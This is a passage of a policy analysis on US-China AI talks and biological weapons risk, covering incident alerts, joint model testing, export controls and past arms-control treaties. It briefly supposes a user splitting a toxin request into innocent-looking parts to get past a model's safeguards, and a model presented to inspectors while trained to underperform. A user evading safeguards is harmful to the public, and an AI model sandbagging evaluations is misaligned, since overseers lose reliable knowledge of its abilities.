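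Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This commitment is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but even weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

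The formal dialogue was due separately by the end of November. UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month, and there is no confirmation yet that it took place.

Neither the US nor China has publicly put biology on the agenda for their AI talks. Before the Washington summit, Bessent named uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by private groups among the risks under discussion. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons as a shared concern, but that is the reporters' description, not either government's.

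The talks could still cover biology as part of the discussion of testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and the largest American developers already test for biological misuse. However, UDN reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the September round. This may make it harder to include biology, because finance and trade officials do not normally deal with pathogens.

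### How far their interests overlap

Chinese institutions have described the biological risk in terms familiar to American officials. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk, because models absorb this knowledge in training and extremists or terrorists could then extract it. The first version, from 2024, already advised developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of their training data. However, the framework is only guidance, and it gives other governments no right to ask whether a Chinese developer follows it.

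Scientists from both countries have been more direct. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, who agreed on several "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The dialogues produced another statement in London in April 2026. The participants speak only for themselves, but some of the Chinese researchers have advised their government, so their agreement is a fair sign of what it might accept.

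The United States and China would both suffer from a private attack with a contagious organism, and neither gains if terrorists become more capable. This shared interest weakens when information about private misuse also reveals something about the state. A rival would learn from detailed test results how good a country's models are at biology, and a visit to a military laboratory could expose the country's defences. The United States has also used its compliance reports to question the purpose of some research at Chinese military medical institutions, and Chinese diplomats have made similar complaints about American laboratories.

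The overlap looks strong enough to support warnings about private users and perhaps some shared testing, but little suggests it would support inspections.

### An alert from one government to another

Most public discussion of the US-China AI incident channel concerns out-of-control computers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. He says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

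A biological channel would need its own reporting threshold. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened or a developer's loss of control over its model. A user's failed attempt to get help with a weapon might not qualify, although a foreign police force would want to know about that user.

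Suppose an American company notices that a customer has spent two weeks asking its model for help with a harmful toxin. He splits his request into innocent-looking parts and mentions that he has bought equipment. His account runs through a foreign server, but other details suggest that he is in Chengdu. The company closes the account and tells the US government, whose specialists read the conversation and judge it serious. They could then send an alert to Beijing along these lines:

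| Information | Include it in the first alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, dates and the analysts' level of confidence | Yes | The police have to decide how quickly to act |
| A suspected attempt to make a toxin, by someone who claims to have equipment | Yes | This describes the danger without helping anyone to reproduce it |
| General safety advice for police officers | Yes | They may have to enter the room |
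| Account details and probable location | After a quick legal check | A mistake could put an innocent person at risk |
| The name of the toxin | Only to a named specialist, if safety or treatment depends on it | Most recipients do not need it |
| His questions and the model's answers | No | They could serve as instructions |
| How he got past the safeguards | No | Other users could copy the method |
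| How the company noticed him | No | Other users could avoid detection |

The Chinese office would confirm that it had received the alert and later say only that the police had found no danger or had secured some materials. If the police found an unknown substance, specialists from the two countries could discuss safe handling over a secure line. The man might be a toxicology student with poor judgement, so neither government should treat the alert as proof of a crime.

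The legal check matters because the same channel could carry a false accusation against a dissident. American and Chinese officials would each want some assurance about how the other country's police would use a name. If the case went to court, prosecutors could request evidence through the two countries' existing agreement on legal assistance, but that process is usually far too slow for a warning.

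The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988 are a useful precedent. Their staff exchange notifications over a direct link in formats the two governments agreed in advance, so during an emergency nobody has to work out what a message should contain or how to translate it.

The channel would not help if the man had downloaded an open model and run it on his own computer, because the developer would never see the conversation. In that case a government could send only a general warning, for instance that testers had found a serious weakness in a particular model's safeguards. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, so this is a large gap in what Beijing could tell Washington.

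### Testing models together

The American and British AI safety institutes have already tested models jointly for biological risk, among other risks. In late 2024 they examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release. The companies volunteered access, the institutes compared their findings, and the published reports described the results without revealing the most sensitive questions. The two countries had decades of practice in sharing intelligence, so rivals would find the arrangement hard to copy.

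A larger network of institutes, launched in November 2024, included nine countries and the European Union, but not China. For its first joint exercise, institutes from three countries tested Meta's open Llama 3.1 model to see how differences in method affected the results. They chose to test general knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages, which are much less sensitive subjects than biology.

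The United States and China could begin by testing open models. Each could download the same two models, one American and one Chinese, and run the same harmless biology questions on both. Neither country would reveal a secret, because both already have the weights. If their results matched, they would have some reason to believe that a given score meant the same thing to both. If the results differed, they could look for the cause without accusing anyone of hiding a dangerous model.

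Closed models are harder for states to check. Each government could test its own companies' systems and report only a broad level of risk, but the other would have to trust the result. Visiting experts could instead watch a test on the host's computers, choosing questions on the day and seeing the scores without getting access to the weights. The host might still show them a weaker version of the model, or one trained to do badly. The questions also carry some risk, because a rival could learn from them which abilities the testers find alarming.

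### Matching rules and the Australia Group

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing for Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could require its own largest developers to test for biological misuse and keep a record that officials could inspect, and then tell the other how it enforced the rule. The two countries' laws would not need to be identical.

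Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover open and closed models, but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for new abilities. The United States has no general federal requirement to test models, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A reciprocal rule would require China to extend its system and the United States to create one. Developers in either country could object that the other country would enforce the rule less strictly.

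Many exporting countries already coordinate their export licensing rules through the Australia Group, which began in 1985 after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with materials from Western companies. The group has 42 member countries plus the European Union, but no treaty or inspectors. Members agree by consensus on lists of chemicals, organisms, equipment and related technology, and each uses its own law to require licences to export them.

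If one member of the Australia Group refuses a sale, the others promise to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so the buyer cannot simply turn to another member. Governments outside the group often resent these controls, but they can change their minds. India criticised such arrangements for decades before joining in 2018.

The lists already include certain software for DNA synthesis machines, so adding AI models would have some precedent. Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a closed biological design tool to a research institute abroad. The Dutch government could treat sending the weights as an export, refuse a licence and notify the other members. If the institute then approached a Japanese company, the Japanese government would consult the Dutch government before deciding whether to grant a licence.

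This works because there is an exporter, an identifiable buyer and a moment when the file leaves the country. When a university publishes a similar tool online, there is no particular buyer, and the university probably needs no licence because public information is usually exempt. The controls would then be stricter for a company that vets its customers than for a laboratory that gives its model to everybody.

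The US Commerce Department faced this problem in January 2025, when it issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted any model whose weights were public. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule would have done little to control biological models anyway, since the genome model Evo 2 was trained with only about a fiftieth as many operations.

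Governments could require a licence to publish model weights, but in the United States this might conflict with freedom of speech. When the US government restricted the publication of encryption software in the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules, and judges accepted that computer code could be protected speech. The government later relaxed the controls. A court might treat weights differently because people cannot read them as they read code, but a government could not rely on that.

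Online access is easier to control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which shows that export rules can cover online services as well as shipped goods. Members of the Australia Group could restrict access to online design tools in the same way. But China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule, and they would probably see a similar rule for biology as another attempt to hold China back.

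Neither China nor Russia belongs to the group. China has its own control list for biological exports, so it could add a matching entry for AI models without joining. But it would have little reason to restrict its companies' open models if American universities could still publish theirs.

### The 1992 agreement on biological sites

Britain, the United States and Russia tried the most demanding kind of small agreement more than thirty years ago. In 1989 a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a vast secret weapons programme. Under pressure, the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four institutes in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but a laboratory worker at one institute told a British visitor that the staff were working with smallpox virus, which only two laboratories in the world had permission to hold.

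President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that September the three governments issued a joint statement in Moscow. It allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors could go wherever they wanted, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. The visits would start in Russia, and Russian teams would then visit comparable American and British sites. A working group was to agree on terms for reciprocal visits to military sites.

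On paper, this gave much more access than the 2001 composite protocol text would have. The three governments also reached agreement within months of Yeltsin's admission.

American and British teams visited several Russian civilian sites between October 1993 and January 1994. They reported production capacity that seemed too large for the stated peaceful work, and buildings that appeared to have once been intended for wartime use. They did not find proof of a current weapons programme. The excess capacity could have been left over from the Soviet period or kept ready for the future, and the teams could not tell which from a few days on site. No neutral body existed to decide what the findings meant.

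A Russian team visited American and British sites in early 1994, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Russia was the main object of suspicion, but because the visits were reciprocal, companies with no connection to a weapons programme had to accept them too. The experience hardened the American drug industry's opposition to inspections.

The process stalled over the military sites, which mattered most because the Soviet armed forces had run their own laboratories as part of the programme. The Russian government insisted on equal access to American and British military facilities, and the three sides never agreed on rules for such visits. The American and British governments also had other priorities in Russia, including the security of its nuclear weapons, and did not want to weaken Yeltsin. The talks had lapsed by the later 1990s. The US government still maintains that Russia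 has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Funding secured some access that the agreement could not. From the mid-1990s, American programmes paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research with foreign partners, which regularly brought Americans into institutes that had once been secret. American specialists also helped to dismantle a large Soviet production plant in newly independent Kazakhstan, whose government wanted to be rid of it. In both cases the hosts benefited from the visitors' presence.

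Reciprocal checks between the United States and China would face the same argument over military sites, and inspectors would have less to look at. Inspectors in 1993 could at least see the size of a production hall. A copy of a model's weights fits on a few drives, and a visitor to a data centre could not tell whether another copy existed elsewhere. The United States would also be seeking access from a strong rival, without the financial help that made Russia more willing to cooperate in the 1990s.

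### Mistrust, outsiders and changes of leader

In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also spoke of establishing American practices and values and then spreading them to the world. Chinese negotiators have little reason to accept rules on those terms, and if he is right that talks depend on an American lead, the United States might lose interest in them once China moved ahead.

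Incident warnings are useful even between governments that distrust each other, because the recipient can check them. If China were warned about a man in Chengdu, for example, its police could investigate. A reassuring test score from a rival's closed model is much less useful, because the recipient cannot verify it. This difference is the best argument for starting with incident warnings, even though they do nothing about a state's own weapons programme.

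A political promise is also hard to enforce. Neither government could take the other to court over a breach, so its main response would be to stop sharing. That threat gives both sides a reason to comply if each regularly receives something valuable, but it does not deter a government that sends little and expects little in return.

Governments can also cut off a channel for reasons that have nothing to do with its subject. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel that depended on trade negotiators could easily stop during a tariff dispute. Technical staff in two permanent offices might be more likely to keep talking.

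Other countries would have no vote in such an agreement, even though an outbreak could reach them and some of their citizens would use the models. They might reasonably suspect two powerful states of deciding which technology everyone else may have. The United States and China could publish their alert format, let other governments adopt it and promise to warn any country in danger. Expanding the arrangement in these ways would widen the protection, but it would also spread sensitive information more widely and give the members more to negotiate.

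The present arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in power. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will inherit a spoken understanding on military AI and a channel whose rules nobody has published. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which has lasted through every change of leader since 1963, rests on a written agreement, and operators at both ends test it every day by exchanging messages.

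## Why these proposals have gained little traction

Governments have not agreed on specific rules for AI and biology under the Convention, through the OECD or between the United States and China. The record supports some of the six most common explanations much better than others. The explanations can be tested because they differ on when governments would be expected to agree, but commentators usually list several together as if all mattered equally.

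Two other negotiations help distinguish between the possible reasons for this lack of traction. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, had achieved very little when they ended in November 2026.

### How the chemical treaty got its inspectors

Governments completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, after more than a decade of work in the Conference on Disarmament, which also decides by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association, the treaty's 193 States Parties must declare their remaining stockpiles, production facilities and some peaceful work with risky chemicals.

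The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was negotiated at a good time. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* points out that the Cold War had ended and that a 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty had opened the way for on-site inspections. The Iran-Iraq war had also shown what chemical weapons do to soldiers and civilians. United Nations investigators had documented their use from 1984, so negotiators had recent evidence of the danger.

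The United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, also admitted what they had. Together they held well over 60,000 tonnes. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its stockpile and never use such weapons. The Heritage Foundation criticised this decision in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* because it wanted the country to keep some as a deterrent. From then on, inspectors could help the United States make sure that other countries gave up their chemical weapons too.

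Where members of the Chemical Weapons Convention admitted to having stockpiles, inspectors had the obvious job of counting the weapons and watching their destruction. Tucker's *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that members had ten years to finish, with a possible five-year extension. The Biological Weapons Convention gave its original members nine months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful use, without inspectors to watch. No State Party now admits to having biological weapons, so inspectors would have to search for weapons that their hosts say do not exist.

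The main American chemical trade association also helped by taking part in trial inspections and lobbying the Senate to approve the treaty. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies about $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. American drug companies could expect no comparable benefit from a biological protocol.

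Of these three conditions, timing probably explains the least. Ward (2004) writes that the chemical treaty's recent adoption, together with revelations about the Iraqi and Soviet biological programmes, created international support for strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention in 1994. The biological talks therefore also began in favourable conditions, with many of the same governments and the same decision rule. They still failed, which suggests that the stockpiles and the industry's support mattered more. The arrival of a new American president in 2001 was also important, and comparing two treaties cannot separate its effect from those of the other conditions.

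The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but they have not prevented every violation. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The treaty's investigators published findings against Syria, and in 2021 the other members voted to suspend some of its rights. The Biological Weapons Convention has no investigators of its own, and its members cannot vote to suspend a member's rights.

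### One state can block consensus

If the consensus rule is the main problem, proposals should fail when a few governments oppose what most others want. The autonomous weapons talks are a clear example. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols.

AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call at the United Nations to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

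Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the five-day conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral source.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
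| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
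| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority still made concessions, and each one weakened the text without persuading Russia to negotiate.

A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible. That is true, but the United States or Russia could block one again in 2028.

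An AI protocol under the Biological Weapons Convention would face the same consensus rule and two of the same opponents of binding commitments. Even overwhelming support would not guarantee its adoption, and its supporters would be under pressure to weaken its wording to get agreement. The 1994 mandate, which called for measures to be included "as appropriate", was already such a compromise. Ward considers it badly flawed and thinks its flaws foreshadowed the collapse of the negotiations. Supporters of an AI protocol would need to decide before the last night of negotiations which wording they would refuse to give up, even if that meant no agreement.

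Dissatisfied governments could also leave the talks and negotiate a treaty elsewhere. When talks on landmines under the conventional weapons treaty disappointed many governments in 1996, Canada invited those that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The same approach would be much less effective for AI if the United States stayed out, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from there, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

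The consensus rule only partly explains why these proposals have gained little traction. Negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same rule. The OECD and bilateral talks offer ways around a veto, but neither route has produced rules on AI and biology. The risk of a veto also doesn't directly explain why nobody has proposed an AI protocol, although some governments may have stayed quiet because they expected a veto.

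### Security or access to technology

Another explanation is that governments cannot agree on how much technology richer countries should share in return for tighter controls. If so, the same disagreement should appear wherever states discuss access to biological resources, including in organisations where no single state has a veto.

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, but they have still struggled to agree. They adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most contentious part, an annex under which countries would share dangerous pathogens and genetic data and receive vaccines, tests and medicines in return. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have failed to produce an agreement on the annex, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and the deadline is now May 2027.

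The positions resemble those in the Biological Weapons Convention talks. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that the African Group wants states or regions to keep control of their pathogen samples and data, so that manufacturers have to sign agreements to use them. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. A government that does not want to depend on charity for vaccines is unlikely to be satisfied with an AI model if a foreign company can withdraw access to it.

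But negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar dispute and still agreed on a treaty. In August 1992, the exporting countries in the Australia Group promised to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with the new treaty. The promise was vague enough for both sides to accept. The group still has its control lists, so importing countries may not accept a similar promise again.

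The dispute over access explains much of the delay in Geneva, where exporters and importers still disagreed about transfer controls in August 2026. But it was only one of several American complaints in 2001, and it explains little about the autonomous weapons talks, where countries argued about limits on the weapons themselves.

### Biology is harder to check

Inspectors can verify a nuclear agreement partly by measuring how much nuclear material a country has. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a country needs large, specialised plants to make it. Chemical weapons are harder to track, but NTI points out that a state must produce them in multi-ton quantities. A biological programme needs much less material and can use ordinary equipment, and because living organisms reproduce, a small stock can be grown into a larger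 one.

AI complicates verification because it adds files that anyone can copy. Chan and colleagues conclude that digital and biological items are far harder to account for than nuclear material, and that designing verification is therefore the central unsolved problem.

If this explanation is right, governments should agree fairly easily when nobody asks for proof of compliance and struggle to agree when somebody does. The record fits well. States agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, within months of dropping serious demands for inspection, and on voluntary annual reports in 1986. Ten years of work on verification, however, failed. The current Working Group has provisionally agreed on most of its text while leaving verification to another group. The United States and China promised human control over nuclear weapons without any means of checking it.

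Difficulty with verification does not explain why the autonomous weapons talks stalled, because governments could not agree to start negotiating, long before they had to work out how to inspect a drone's software. An agreement to warn other countries about AI incidents would also need little verification, yet no state has formally proposed one for biology.

Officials can also use the difficulty as an excuse, because governments disagreed even in 2001 about how much a verification system had to achieve.

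### Diplomacy is slower than AI

Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the Working Group on biological weapons and represented Brazil at the autonomous weapons conference, told AP that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

The last Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention opened in November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is due in 2027. According to Epoch AI figures reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading language model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Before that, according to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had led for about a year. At seven weeks each, about 37 models would take the lead between one Review Conference and the next.

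The comparison is slightly unfair because Epoch's index measures general ability, not skill in biology, and a new top model may be only a little better than the last. A rule that applied to any model above a certain level of risk would not need rewriting each time a new model took the lead.

Slowness does not explain the earlier cases either. The 2001 protocol collapsed for reasons other than biotechnology overtaking it, although Mahley worried that fixed definitions would become outdated. In November 2026, delegates produced several new versions of the autonomous weapons text in two days, but Russia would not accept negotiations.

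### Private companies and the fear of losing a race

Private firms hold most of the knowledge that an AI protocol would regulate, and their governments may not want to slow them down. If so, countries with leading AI companies would probably resist most strongly, especially when a rival is close behind.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of this reasoning. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI and Google told the US government that they were in a global competition, and OpenAI named the Chinese Communist Party as the rival. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters defended the ban as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

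The race is close by most measures. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A government could conclude that even a short delay for safety tests would be dangerous. Abiri argues instead that a lead that disappears within months is a poor reason to give up permanent safeguards. He adds that deregulation would spread biological weapons capabilities to rivals and private groups. This second argument depends partly on a forecast of how much models will help people with modest resources. The laboratory trial with novices did not confirm that forecast for the models of 2025.

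Commercial objections to arms control predate the AI race. When the United States rejected the draft BWC protocol in 2001, it mentioned a risk to "confidential business information", as quoted by Dando and Whitby. The chemical industry expected to gain from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also suggests that commercial interests affect support for a treaty. In the autonomous weapons talks, military competition mattered more, and AP describes both Russia and the United States as wanting fewer limits on developing the technology.

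However, rules on biology should be among the easier ones for AI companies to accept. Almost none of their legitimate customers want help with a weapon, and the heads of several companies have publicly supported mandatory DNA screening. They would probably object to the rest of a protocol, because required testing before a model's release could delay every product, including those unrelated to biology.

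### Disputed and secret evidence

Governments may also be waiting for clearer proof of harm. Two precedents support this explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed well-documented attacks, and interest in biological verification revived after the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light.

Biological evidence is often slow to emerge. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and caused a serious outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until the 1990s. States still accuse one another and have no way to settle these disputes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States has accused North Korea as well as Russia.

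With AI, governments do not even have an agreed incident to investigate. The most sensitive test results are also confidential, so a worried government may rely on results that it cannot show to anybody, while a sceptical one can cite the published trial.

Evidence of harm seems more likely to start negotiations than to produce an agreement, so more evidence would not necessarily be enough. Even the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 did not persuade the American government to revive the protocol. Campaigners say that armies in some conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, yet binding rules on them are no closer.

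### The case for acting at home instead

The lack of an international agreement may matter less than supporters of one think. An AI company can change a safeguard within days, and a government can pass a law or attach conditions to its funding without needing Russia or Iran to agree. The new American rules on synthetic DNA will take full effect in October 2027, about five years before the proposed verification group is due to report. Courts, police and regulators can also enforce national rules.

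A weak treaty could do harm, because a violator such as the Soviet Union could pass a limited inspection and use the result to dismiss justified suspicions. Ward argues that if the United States had stayed in the protocol talks, it would eventually have had to abandon them or accept a text that seriously damaged the Convention.

The argument about speed is largely right. The danger of false assurance is real but easy to overstate, because it is well known that the Convention has no inspectors, and American officials have for years accused Russia, a member, of violating it. The Convention has also been useful without inspectors. CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That is hard to prove, but no State Party has ever withdrawn, although doing so requires only three months' notice and a statement to the Security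 Council.

More seriously, national action leaves out other countries and models that nobody controls. Chan and colleagues find that cloud companies check their customers inconsistently and that regulators have no binding system for verifying DNA synthesis or access to models. Even the European Union's AI rules partly exempt models that developers release openly.

Company safeguards may also do little to delay misuse. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. If the gap is similar for biological skills, a closed model's refusal may delay someone by only a few months.

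International delay is a good reason for governments to act at home first, but national laws will not apply to developers abroad. A treaty would not fix this unless the countries that produce open models joined it. Still, national action and treaties can support each other, as they did when the United States' decision to give up its chemical weapons made an agreement easier to reach.

### Which explanations fit best

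The table compares each explanation with five parts of the record, including the success of the chemical treaty. "Yes" means that someone who believed the explanation would have expected that result. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable reader could change a few of them.

| Explanation | Chemical treaty succeeded | Protocol failed in 2001 | Working Group is stuck on its hardest issues | Autonomous weapons talks produced little | No state has proposed an AI protocol |
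|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification is harder for biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Companies and the fear of losing a race | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| One state can block consensus | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence is disputed or secret | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Security conflicts with access | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Diplomacy is slower than AI | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

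The difficulty of verification comes first because it explains why the chemical weapons negotiations succeeded and the biological ones failed, even though the two outcomes came within a decade of each other under the same decision rule. It also helps to explain why companies and defence ministries objected. Where peaceful and banned work look alike, inspectors have to see more of the peaceful work to learn anything, which puts more secrets at risk.

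Company interests and the consensus rule score about the same, but company interests and rivalry rank second because they help explain why a government objects, while the consensus rule only gives its objection more power. Talks between Washington and Beijing support this ranking. No third country can veto those talks, but rivalry still affects them, since Bessent has linked the fact that they are happening at all to an American lead in AI.

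The consensus rule is still a strong third reason. Russia would have opposed rules on autonomous weapons anyway, but the consensus rule let it decide what more than a hundred other governments could agree to. Changing the rule would therefore produce more agreed texts, but the states that now block them would probably not sign.

Disputed evidence ranks fourth, though it may best explain why there is no AI proposal. It would rank higher if a serious incident led quickly to negotiations. The conflict between security and access ranks fifth because it strongly affects negotiations in Geneva and at the WHO but explains little about the other cases. Slow diplomacy ranks last because, although it makes detailed AI rules much harder to maintain, the 2001 protocol failed before modern AI existed, and faster meetings would not have changed Moscow's instructions in November 2026.
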